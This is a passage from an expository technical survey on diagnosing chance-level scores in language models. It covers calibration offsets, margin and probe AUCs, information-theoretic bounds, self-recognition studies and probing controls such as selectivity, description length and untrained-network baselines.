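Contextual calibration assumes that the bias on an empty input equals the bias on a real one. On the logic items, its accuracy reached only 55.9%, and the estimated offset moved by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder. Later methods estimate the bias from real items. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) subtracts each answer's average log-probability over about 100 items with balanced labels. On simple yes/no reading questions, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 59.0% to 87.9%, compared with 70.8% for contextual calibration. On four-option exam questions, contextual calibration lowered the same model's accuracy by 9.5 to 14 points.

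A correction fitted for one prompt may not work for another. Bhatt and Ivanova found that only about 10% of transfers between prompts or between models kept at least 80% of the benefit, their threshold for success. Villuri and colleagues had more success between phrasings with similar offsets, where accuracy was 77% to 83%, but accuracy fell to between 63% and 75% where the offsets differed by two standard deviations. Estimating the offset again for each model and prompt is safer.

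Some output faults are unrelated to the cut-off. Qwen3-8B scored 84.8% when it could reply freely, while the 4-billion-parameter model in the same family scored 93.2%. The larger model's margins were slightly better, but 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. It got 93.7% of the rest right, and applying a fitted cut-off to its margins gave 94.2% accuracy.

Subtracting a constant also fails when the model swaps the meanings of the answer symbols. When the prompt assigned "B" to valid conclusions and "A" to invalid ones, the 4-billion-parameter model's margins had an AUC of 0.03 with one option order, which means it separated the conclusions almost perfectly but attached the wrong letters. Subtracting a constant doesn't change how the margins rank the items, so even the best cut-off gave every item the same answer, and accuracy stayed at about 50%. Using meaningful answer words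 avoids the problem, and flipping the sign of the margins corrects it.

### Three regimes and the four explanations

For a model whose answers carry no information, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes by comparing the AUC of the margin with that of the best probe. These regimes cover the four explanations only roughly:

| Regime | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | Explanations still open |
|---|---|---|---|
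| Miscalibration | High | High | None needed for the chance score, since the cut-off accounts for it |
| Misalignment | Near 0.5 | High | Unread or entangled |
| Absence | Low | About as low | Absent or unlearned |

"Absence" here means that linear probes detect little beyond what the margin shows. This is broader than "absent" as defined for the four explanations, because the input may still determine the answer. A diagnosis of misalignment is also provisional, because a probe can succeed on a distinction that the model never learned.

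Real models can fall between regimes. For Qwen3-0.6B, the probe's AUC was 0.076 higher than the margin's, so a little information was lost before the margin, but the cut-off caused most of the poor performance. At 8 billion parameters, the gap was 0.008. Speech models can show a similar decision-rule gap, where the logits separate the classes better than the answers do.

A second task tested whether the comparison would correctly show that there was little to find. In this task, an ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model judges whether a stated final position is true. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path with the same number of steps, so true and false positions had identical distributions. A probe given only the stated position had an AUC of 0.500.

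Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every maze item. On paths of four to six steps, its margin AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, which the researchers read as essentially nothing. The signal is small but perhaps not zero, because with 1,600 independent items split equally, a model with no ability would have a margin AUC within about 0.03 of 0.5. The moves determine the endpoint, so the input contained the distinction, and "largely unlearned" fits better than "absent from the input". On paths of two or three steps, the margin AUC was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704, which indicates partial ability and a mixture of regimes. A 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% on the maze with a margin AUC of 0.799, and correcting its offset raised the score to 70.9%.

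### What the AUC may be measuring

A margin with a high AUC separates the classes, but it may do so using something other than the target distinction. In the logic task, some foils are implausible even to a reader who hasn't seen the premises. Villuri and colleagues tested for this effect by removing the premises and fitting a probe to the model's states for the conclusion alone. The probe's AUC was 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the original premises and 0.828 with premises from another argument. Much of the signal therefore did not depend on the premises.

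How much the probe's accuracy depended on the premises varied with the type of foil. For foils that negated the conclusion, the probe without premises reached 0.933. For foils that swapped the roles of two things in a sentence, it fell to 0.592, while the probe with premises stayed at 0.915. The result on the role-swap foils is the best evidence that the model computed something about validity. But these controls apply to the hidden states, so they don't establish how much of the margin's 0.887 comes from plausibility.

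The problem is worse when a model writes its own conclusions. Probes on its hidden states seemed to predict whether a conclusion would be correct, but ten visible features of the text, including its length and whether it was complete, predicted this as well or better. In the 4-billion-parameter model, with two stronger language models judging correctness, these features had an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. Many wrong answers were fragments, so they were recognizable as wrong from the text alone. Simpler keyword-based labels had also exaggerated the apparent signal, because they partly measured the answer's form. A yes/no task prevents the answer's form from revealing its correctness in this way.

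Linguists have argued over what a relative comparison such as the AUC can establish. In an earlier study, researchers asked GPT-3 models whether sentences were grammatical and concluded that the models were biased towards "yes" and could not tell good sentences from bad. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) instead paired each grammatical sentence with a near-identical ungrammatical one and compared the models' probabilities for the two. The models scored at or near ceiling on all but one construction, on which people also did badly. Yet two older models stayed near chance when asked for a judgement with the same prompt that people had received. For those two models, sentence probabilities showed an ability that direct questions did not. This differs from a case in which the YES/NO margin separates the classes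 well but the cut-off is badly placed.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports the objection that people judge each sentence's grammaticality on its own, not by comparing it with other sentences. This objection matters if the claim is that a model can judge single sentences, because a model with an AUC of 1 can still get half of them wrong. Comparison is still the right test for diagnosing a chance score, because it shows whether the model's output contains the distinction at all.

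The logic and maze results come from synthetic English tasks and models of up to 8 billion parameters. Villuri and colleagues did not intervene on hidden states, so they did not test whether the model uses the information that their probes found. They also leave open whether the same pattern across answers, margins and probes holds on natural tasks with uncertain labels. Offsets do occur on natural tasks. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) compared language models' ratings with participants' own questionnaire scores, 30.2% of which were above the usual cut-off for depression. Depending on the model and prompt, the share of participants flagged ranged from 0% to 100%. Even among model-prompt combinations with an AUC of at least 0.70, two with AUCs within 0.02 of each other typically differed by 28 percentage points in the share flagged.

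## Testing whether the information is in the input

If a model's margins don't separate the classes either, the cut-off can't explain its chance score. It makes sense to check next whether the information is missing from the input, because this check doesn't require access to hidden states.

### The best possible score

Suppose 30% of a chatbot's messages contain the word "certainly", 20% of people's messages do, and the messages are otherwise alike. Someone who receives one message and knows these rates should answer "chatbot" if the word appears and "person" if it doesn't. That rule is right for 30% of the chatbot's messages and 80% of people's, so its balanced accuracy is 55%. No other rule does better, because nothing else in the message depends on its source.

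The total variation distance, or TV, extends this to any two classes. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here the event is that the message contains the word, and TV is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. A TV of 0 means that the distributions are identical, which is the strict case of absence, and a TV of 1 means that they never overlap. For balanced classes,

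best accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2

The formula follows from Le Cam's lemma, a standard result in statistics that *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies to machine-written text. By the lemma, the false-positive and false-negative rates of any rule add up to at least 1 − TV. Balanced accuracy is one minus half that sum. An ideal observer, who knows how probable each input is under both distributions, reaches the limit by picking the class that makes the input more probable.

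The AUC has a limit too. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At any cut-off, the hit rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the two classes' input distributions, and it can't exceed 1. The AUC is the area under the graph of hit rate against false-alarm rate, so these two limits cap it at 0.5 + TV − TV²/2. With a TV of 0.1, the AUC can be at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595.

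The messages in the example have an AUC of only 0.55, below the maximum of 0.595, because 62% of the pairs tie. To reach the maximum, a tenth of the chatbot's messages would have to be ones that no person would write, a tenth of people's messages would have to be ones that the chatbot never produces, and the rest would have to be equally likely from either. The best possible accuracy is 55% in both cases. A model that scores 54% on such a task is close to the best possible accuracy, even though its score looks like chance.

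An observer may be able to identify a source from several samples but not from one. About 30 of 100 independent messages from the chatbot contain "certainly", compared with about 20 of 100 from people. Answering "chatbot" when the count is 25 or more, and "people" otherwise, is right about 88% of the time. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the total variation distance between batches approaches 1 exponentially fast as the batches grow, provided the samples are independent and the two sources differ at all. An observer used to test whether the information is absent should therefore get the same amount of input per decision as the model. A classifier that can identify an account from 100 posts doesn't show that a single post contains enough information for a model to do the same.

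### Substitutes for the ideal observer

Nobody knows the probability of every possible text or photograph, and Sadasivan and colleagues say that estimating TV for text from a finite sample is extremely challenging. In practice, researchers use other observers in place of the ideal one. If an observer has a balanced accuracy of A on held-out items, then TV is at least 2A − 1, apart from sampling error. An accuracy of 80% therefore means that TV is at least 0.6, but an accuracy of 50% gives no information about TV because the bound is 0 and TV is never negative.

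| Test | What success proves | What failure supports |
|---|---|---|
| Labels fixed by construction | The distinction is present, if a rule recovers each label from the input | The distinction is absent, if both classes yield identical inputs |
| Human judges | Something in what the judges received separates the classes | Absence is a little likelier, but people can miss patterns or lack the skill |
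| Classifier trained on the raw input | Some difference separates the classes, perhaps not the target distinction | Absence is likelier, especially if several kinds of classifier fail with ample data |
| Stronger model | The distinction is present, unless the model remembers the items or uses some other cue | Absence is a little likelier, but the models may share a weakness |

Only the way an input was constructed can prove that the information is missing from it. For example, if an angry and a neutral reading of a sentence are both transcribed as the same five words, comparing the two transcripts is enough to show that nothing in them distinguishes the readings. The way an input was constructed can also prove that the information is there even though a model fails the task, as it did for the maze task.

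A classifier's failure may be only weak evidence that the information is missing from the input. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which language model had written a text. On texts from four base models, where chance is 25%, a classifier built on BERT, an older language model, reached 66.0%, and one built on a newer model reached 87.3%. The texts were the same, so the difference came from the classifiers.

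In another test, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which sampling method had produced a response from Llama-3.1-8B. The classifier scored 59.6% at distinguishing greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, from softmax sampling, which draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. It scored 50.0% on a pair of random methods. Someone with the model and the original prompt could rerun greedy decoding and check whether it reproduces the response. That person has more information than the classifier, which received only the response, but no amount of extra training data would have revealed this way of solving the task.

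### Where to measure the input

Testing the original file may not show whether the information reaches the model, because software processes the file first. The software may cut a long document to a maximum length, split it into tokens, shrink an image or turn a recording into vectors, and each step can discard the distinction being tested. Suppose a photograph is 4,000 pixels wide and the answer depends on a printed letter 20 pixels wide. If the software shrinks the photograph to a width of 400 pixels, the letter is 2 pixels wide and probably unreadable. A human judge could still read it easily in the original.

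By the data-processing inequality, processing can't add information about the distinction, so success on the processed input shows that the original contained it too. Processing can remove information, though, so it makes sense to test at the last point before the part of the system under diagnosis. For text, one can turn the tokens the model received back into words and read them. For images, one can look at the resized version. Nobody can read the vectors from an audio encoder, so that test requires a trained classifier, whose failure wouldn't prove that the information is missing. If a classifier does well on the raw recordings and several kinds of classifier fail on the encoder's output, the encoder probably lost the information.

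Shortening an input doesn't always remove the distinction. When Sun and colleagues truncated responses from commercial chat models to a single token, their classifiers still identified the source about half the time, compared with 20% by chance. Accuracy improved little beyond 256 tokens.

### Failing to see and failing to know

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, tried to separate visual errors from knowledge errors in four vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A question such as "What area is this insect native to?" requires the model to recognize the insect and know where it is native, so a wrong answer alone doesn't show which step failed.

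The researchers first asked the model whether the image showed a particular species or person, using the correct name and then three wrong names of the same general kind. To pass, the model had to say yes to the correct name and no to the other three. A model that always says yes never passes, and one that picks yes or no at random passes one time in 16. If the model passed but had answered the original question incorrectly, the researchers repeated that question with the name included. If the new answer was correct, the model knew the fact but had failed to retrieve it from the image, and they labeled the error an "unrecallable fact". If the answer was still wrong, they labeled it an "unknown fact".

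| Outcome | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognize the subject | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Recognized it, answered only when given the name | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Recognized it, failed even with the name | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |

The ranges cover the four models. Most errors came after recognition, so better images would not have fixed them. Even the errors in the top row are weak evidence that the information was missing from the input, because these were clear photographs of known subjects, and a model that has never learned to recognize a rare moth will fail even on a perfect picture of it.

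To create real perceptual failures, Vo and colleagues took images that a model recognized, degraded them in steps with blur, noise, compression and lower resolution, and kept the first version that the model no longer recognized. Since the model recognized the clear image, the degradation caused the failure, but the degraded image may still contain enough information for a better observer to recognize it. In a later experiment, GPT-5 repaired images that probes had flagged as degraded, and some of the models' gains in accuracy came from these repairs. GPT-5 had only the degraded image and its general knowledge to work from, so at least some of those images probably still contained enough information to identify their subjects.

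The researchers describe their categories as operational and don't claim that they identify true causes. An image can pass the recognition check even if the model represents its subject too coarsely to answer the question. Digitally added blur may not resemble the cropping, odd angles and obstructions in ordinary photographs.

### Leaked cues

The opposite error is to mistake some other difference between the classes for the target distinction. If the forged banknotes in a test were all photographed on a darker table than the genuine ones, a classifier could score 100% without using anything on the notes. A researcher could then conclude that the images contain evidence of forgery even if their resolution is too low to show any.

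In one experiment, Vo and colleagues trained probes on the image representations of four models to separate subjects that a model didn't know from subjects that it no longer recognized once the image was degraded. The probes were nearly perfect for three of the models. But every image in one class was degraded and every image in the other was clear, so a blur detector could probably have done as well. The researchers warn against generalizing from this result to natural failures of sight.

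A matched foil differs from its partner only in the target distinction. Photographing every note on the same table under the same light would be a first step. Vo and colleagues applied the same idea by replacing one mammal's name with another's, since a model could reject the name of a bridge without identifying the mammal in the image. However, matching covers only the cues that someone has thought of, and editing items to make them match can introduce new cues.

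A part-input control removes the part of the input that the target distinction depends on and tests whether an observer still succeeds. Vo and colleagues replaced each image with a white canvas and discarded every question that any of the four models could still answer. This step and a filter for yes/no and either/or questions together cut the plant and animal set from 4,400 questions to 2,116, and the other set from 6,300 to 4,863. In the logic study, removing the premises exposed a similar leak. A chance score on the control makes a leak less likely but doesn't rule one out, because the observer may have missed a usable cue.

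### Can a model recognize its own writing?

Self-recognition is a discrimination task in which a model judges whether it wrote a text. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models each write 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Each model then had to pick the writer of every text from a list of the ten models. Accuracy was 10.3% on one set and 10.9% on the other. Chance is 10%, and the researchers' 95% intervals for both sets included it.

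GPT and Claude models wrote 40% of the texts but were named in 94.0% of the answers for short texts and 97.7% for long ones. A model that always names the same candidate scores exactly 10%, regardless of what it can tell from the text. Bai and colleagues analyzed answers, not logits, so a strong preference for famous names may have hidden some ability to rank the candidates.

The results of their yes/no version need even more careful interpretation. Only a tenth of the texts were a model's own, so always answering "no" gives 90% accuracy. The models averaged 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, but a score below 90% doesn't by itself mean that a model can't discriminate. A model that recognized 80% of its own texts and rejected 80% of the others would score 80%. The F1 score, which combines the share of a model's own texts that it claimed with the share of its claims that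 were right, is better evidence of failure. The hypothetical model would have an F1 of 44%, while every model tested was below 30%.

The texts probably did differ. Sun and colleagues' best classifier correctly identified which of five commercial models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, had written a text 97.1% of the time. In a similar test with smaller models, its accuracy was 96.3%, falling to 93.0% when the researchers asked the models for short answers and 91.4% when they asked for plain text without formatting. These were older models answering different prompts, so the results make it likely, but don't prove, that the texts Bai and colleagues used also contained information that identified the writer. Bai and colleagues' ten candidates also included three GPT models, and models from one family are harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, the classifier's accuracy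 was 59.8%, with chance at 25%.

Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, compared two observers on the same texts. They had four models summarize 8,192 news articles in one or two sentences, and set these summaries against ones that people had written. One observer used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

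A model should assign higher probability to its own summaries than to a person's, so one observer used that probability to tell them apart. The other was a linear classifier trained on the model's hidden states, averaged over the text. The table gives the AUC of each observer, with and without the article and instructions used to produce the summary.

| Model | Hidden states, with prompt | Perplexity, with prompt | Hidden states, no prompt | Perplexity, no prompt |
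|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.323 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.479 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.475 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.998 | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.523 |

Without the prompt, perplexity separated the Llama models' summaries from human ones at close to chance, probably because names and events are hard to predict without the article, whoever wrote the summary. Ministral's perplexity was lower on the human summaries than on its own, and the researchers suggest that the human summaries may have been in its training data. The linear classifier separated the same Llama summaries from human ones almost perfectly, so one failed test doesn't show that the information is absent, even when the test has full access to the model's probabilities.

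Length could reveal whether a human or Ministral wrote a summary. Human summaries averaged 25.7 tokens and Ministral's averaged 44.0. If the lengths are normally distributed, length alone would give an AUC of about 0.91. Ardoin and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of nearly equal length, and they also removed capitals and punctuation. The classifier's accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point in every news category, so length was not its main cue.

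A larger problem with comparing this result to Bai and colleagues' is that the task was to distinguish a model's text from human text, not from other models' text. When Ardoin and colleagues tested the classifier trained on Llama-3.1-8B on Ministral's summaries, it separated them from human ones with 98.7% accuracy, slightly above the 98.0% it got on Llama's own. Much of what it had learned was evidently a difference between machines and people. The classifier trained on Ministral fell from 99.9% to between 77% and 81% on Llama's summaries, so some of its signal was specific to Ministral.

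In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five large models each read the answers that all five had written to the same 20 prompts, and measured the entropy of each reader's next-token predictions. For every model, entropy was lower on its own text than on any other model's. Since this held for all five readers, one model writing unusually predictable text can't explain it. The gap was close to zero for models of about 2 billion parameters. These results are averages, so they don't show how often one could identify the writer of a single text.

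Studies that ask models directly whether they wrote a text have produced conflicting results. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the conflict to how researchers ask. Models generally did better when choosing between two texts than when judging one. Any observer would show part of that gain. With a d' of 1, an ideal observer is right 69% of the time on single texts and 76% of the time on pairs. The models also tended to claim whichever text seemed better as their own. They were close to perfect against weaker writers and below chance against stronger ones, so their average accuracy over many opponents can be near 50% even if their accuracy against each one is far from it.

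St. Amand and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on a small set of texts labeled as their own or another model's. Accuracy generally rose, even in question formats absent from the training. Training can't add information to the test texts, so where accuracy rose above chance, those texts must already have contained a difference that the models hadn't been using to answer.

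## Testing whether the model has learned the distinction

If the input contains the distinction but the model's margins don't separate the classes, the next step is to fit a probe to the hidden states. Fitting one takes a few lines of code, but choosing the hidden states, the kind of probe, the held-out items and the comparison scores takes most of the work. A poor choice can make the probe succeed on a distinction the model never learned, or fail on one it did learn.

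*FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about sensor recordings from industrial robots, has an unusually complete protocol. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, recordings written out as numbers, then probed the model's hidden states for whether the robot had a fault and which of six common faults it was.

### Fitting the probe

A probe needs one vector per item, so the first choice is which token positions to use. *FactoryBench* used the last position of the prompt and the average over all positions in the recording, which may hold information that doesn't reach the last position. It did this at every layer from 0 (the token vectors before any processing) to 36.

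A probe can miss most of the information in a model's hidden states if it reads them at the wrong positions. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tried to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions from its hidden states while it reasoned. A linear probe reached 31.85% accuracy at its best layer, where chance is 25%. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each position, reached 87.98%. The same attention probe trained on random labels reached only 28.24%, so the higher score didn't come from the probe learning to answer the questions itself.

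Errors in preparing the prompt can also make a probe fail. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports a probe on Mistral-7B that had an AUC of 0.534 when the software inserted the prompt's opening marker twice. Removing the duplicate changed both the AUC and the selected layer, but the researchers lacked the control runs needed to interpret the new value. An easy precaution is to probe the same states for something they must contain, such as the topic of the text. If that probe fails too, the states were probably extracted incorrectly.

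Scanning all the layers is worthwhile because the best one is hard to guess. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found that the last layer was the best only when scores were near the ceiling, and that scanning could raise AUC by up to 6 points.

The usual first probe is logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because hidden states have many dimensions, and a linear rule with more weights than examples can fit almost any set of labels perfectly. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, had 8,192 numbers per state and only 100 examples. High accuracy on the training items is therefore not evidence that the model has learned the distinction. *FactoryBench* also reduced each state to 256 principal components, the directions along which the states vary most. It computed these directions from the training items alone, so the held-out items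 could not influence them. This reduction can discard a distinction that accounts for little of the variation, so it makes sense to repeat a failed probe without it.

Held-out items should come from groups that are absent from the probe's training data. A group is a set of items that share content, such as several windows cut from one robot recording or several questions about one person. If a group is split between training and test, the probe can memorize its label. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model's answers about scientists were correct. One probe had an AUC of 0.730 when no scientist appeared in both training and test, and 0.904 when scientists could appear in both.

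Splitting groups can also push a score below chance. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, the items came in nearly identical pairs with opposite labels. When a random split put one member of a pair in training and the other in test, the probe tended to give the test item its partner's label, and accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244. Keeping pairs together raised it to 0.56.

Another sign of leakage is success on a comparison that should be uninformative. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found AUCs near 1 for probes distinguishing two models trained on random splits of the same kind of data, because identical vectors had landed in both the probes' training and test sets. Grouping doesn't always change the result, but the only way to find out is to run the grouped version. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026),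 the AUC was 0.995 without grouping and 0.996 with it.

The choice of layer must not depend on the test items either. Suppose a model has no information about a two-class distinction, and we test a probe at each of 37 layers on 61 items. Each accuracy has a standard error of 6.4 points, and if the 37 results were independent, the best would average about 64%. Neighboring layers give similar results, so the real inflation is smaller, but it can still change a conclusion. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probed models of brain recordings, found that choosing the layer on test data raised the peak by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the output but fell behind it when the researchers chose the layer on separate data. The *FactoryBench* protocol avoids this problem by choosing the layer through cross-validation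 within the training recordings, holding out whole recordings each time.

The confidence interval should also account for the groups. A bootstrap over groups draws whole groups at random from the test set, with replacement, recomputes the accuracy each time, and takes the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. Suppose the test set has 60 items, three from each of 20 recordings, and the model always gets all three items from a recording right or all three wrong. At 50% accuracy, the interval is then about ±22 points, but treating the items as independent gives ±13. An interval that keeps shrinking as one cuts more windows from the same recordings suggests that the calculation is treating those windows as independent.

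A permutation test measures how accurate the whole procedure is when the labels are unrelated to the data. For each layer, *From Behavior to Mechanism* shuffled the labels and repeated the entire fit 200 times, then required the real accuracy to exceed the range of accuracies from the shuffled runs. If the main result is the accuracy of the best layer, each shuffled run should also use the accuracy of its own best layer.

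### Control tasks

A probe that passes all these checks may still owe its score to its own ability to memorize. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure that ability. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using hidden states from ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred. "Bank" might always count as an adverb. Nothing about grammar helps with this task, so a probe can only succeed by identifying each word and memorizing its label. They defined

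selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so its high score is weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking the hidden layer made the network more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Training on fewer sentences also made it more selective on this task, but dropout, a common method that randomly switches off units during training, did not.

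Control tasks work only if memorizing labels during training helps on the test, so each word keeps the same label in both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the control more simply as random labels on the inputs. If every item gets its own random label and the test items are new, even a probe that can memorize everything scores at chance. This version can reveal leakage between training and test, but not an overpowered probe. *FactoryBench* used this kind of control, and its fault-presence probe beat the shuffled-label version by 0.34.

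For whole prompts, the control must use some structure other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used position. Its probes predicted which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer if copied into another run, and states from earlier in the reasoning succeeded more often. One control gave all states at the same position a single random label, to measure how much a probe could gain by recognizing position. A second control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they had learned more than position.

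*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes selectivity because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but always has one label in the control task. The best solution to the control is a lookup table, so the control is an odd substitute for a language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. A hidden state usually encodes which word it belongs to, so success on the control reflects the state as well as the probe. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the property is missing.

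### Weak and strong probes

A linear probe misses any distinction that requires combining numbers nonlinearly, such as the product of pitch and loudness in the earlier example of angry voices. A small neural network used as the probe can compute that product, but it may do so even when the model itself does not.

Researchers disagree about which error is worse. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, list arguments for simple probes, for complex ones, and for a series of increasing power. They treat the choice as a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property. A series is the most informative choice for diagnosing a chance score. One fits a linear probe and then a small network to the trained model's states, and repeats both fits on the raw input and on an untrained network's states. If the small network succeeds equally well on the raw input, its success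 on the trained model's states is no evidence of learning. If it succeeds only on the trained model's states, the model has probably learned something that the linear probe missed.

### Measuring the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of how hard the probe has to work. Imagine that two people both have the hidden states, but only one has the labels and wants to send them in as few bits as possible. In the online version of the method, she sends the first block of labels without any compression. Both people then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With K classes, blocks that end at items t₁, t₂, …, n, and a probe pᵢ trained on the first tᵢ items, the total is

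L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in the next block | their hidden states)

Suppose there are 100 recordings, half of them angry, and their labels are sent in blocks of 10, 30 and 60. The first block takes 10 bits. If the probe's average penalty is 0.5 bits per label on the second block and 0.2 on the third, the total is 10 + 15 + 12 = 37 bits. A probe that learns more slowly, with average penalties of 1 bit and 0.6 bits, needs 76. The two probes might have the same accuracy after training on all 100 recordings, but the first learned the pattern from fewer of them.

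Description length can distinguish real labels from random ones when a probe's accuracy does not. At ELMo's layer 0, where each word's vector ignores its context, a probe scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random control labels. But the description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels, was 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the random ones. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them, but the real labels had the shorter description length in all ten.

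Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. When the layers above the word vectors were replaced with random ones, accuracy on parts of speech at layer 1 fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but description length grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. Usable information doesn't capture this difference, because it doesn't account for the number of examples needed to find the best probe.

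### What the input already provides

Even a probe that learns quickly may be using information that is obvious from the input. One way to check is to fit the same kind of probe to simple features of the input, such as word counts or the averages and extremes of a sensor signal. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama-3.1-8B predicted three properties of what a request would require and got all three right 94.0% of the time. A classifier using only word counts reached 83.3%, so most of that accuracy was possible without the model. The gap was wider on requests with misleading wording, where the probes got 60.5% and the word-count classifier 38.6%.

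Subtracting one score from the other can understate what the model adds. Suppose a word list gives the right part of speech for 90% of words, and a hidden state records the part of speech only for the other 10%, where context decides. A probe on the hidden state alone might be right 30% of the time, which is 60 points worse than the word list. Hewitt and colleagues instead give the probe both:

conditional score = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

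Perf is the probe's performance, B is the baseline (here the word list), h is the hidden state, and 0 is a block of zeros used in place of h. In the example, the probe reaches 100% with both the word list and the hidden state, so the hidden state adds 10 points.

Conditional probing changed a conclusion about ELMo. When the word vectors' score is subtracted from each layer's score, the information about parts of speech beyond the word vectors appears to fall from 0.20 bits at the first layer to 0.16 at the second. The conditional scores were 0.22 and 0.20, so the second layer had lost little of the information that context adds. Most of the apparent decline was in information that the word vectors already supplied.

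A probe can also be compared with a baseline built from the model's output. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) predicted which physics questions would lead a language model to use a shortcut. A probe had an AUC only 0.033 higher than a predictor based on the model's uncertainty about its answer, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. Adding hidden states to all the other predictors combined raised the AUC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the interval for that gain just included zero. The study's 135 groups of questions were too few to show whether the hidden states contributed anything new.

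### The untrained network

A raw-input baseline depends on the researcher choosing the right summary of the input. An untrained network with the same architecture avoids that choice because its random layers mix the input in many ways. The researcher runs the same items through both networks, fits the same probes, and compares the results layer by layer.

Untrained networks vary with their random weights, so the trained model should be compared with more than one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) used 100 untrained networks and expressed the trained model's advantage in standard deviations of the untrained networks' scores. For spatial information, the advantage in the final layers was about 25 standard deviations. Random networks may score almost alike, so an advantage of many standard deviations can still be a small difference in raw score. A report should therefore give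 the raw difference too.

The choice of which weights to randomize also matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* kept the trained token vectors and randomized the layers above them, as Voita and Titov did. This shows what those layers learned. To measure everything the model learned, including word meanings, one has to randomize the token vectors too.

On fault detection, this baseline changes what the probe scores in *FactoryBench* mean:

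| Source of the prediction | Is there a fault? | Which of six faults? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B's own answers | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Probe on summary statistics of the signal | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Probe on the untrained network | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Probe on Qwen3-4B | 0.83 | 0.49 |

The third and fourth rows leave no sign that training contributed anything to the result in the first column. Without those rows, the column would look like a textbook case of a model that contains the answer but doesn't output it. For the type of fault, a comparison with the signal statistics alone would have suggested that the model had learned something, since 0.49 is well above 0.30. The comparison with the untrained network doesn't support that conclusion, and the trained and untrained networks both averaged 0.45 over three random seeds.

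The researchers call fault presence a "read-out failure", though they acknowledge that the trained model adds nothing to how decodable it is. That label is stronger than the controls support. The model reported an anomaly in every recording, and since only 38% of the recordings had a fault, this alone explains a score of 0.37. A badly placed cut-off produces this pattern, but the study gives no AUC for the model's margins on this question, so it is unclear whether the margins separated faulty recordings from healthy ones. The study also covers only one model, with test sets of 151 and 61 items.

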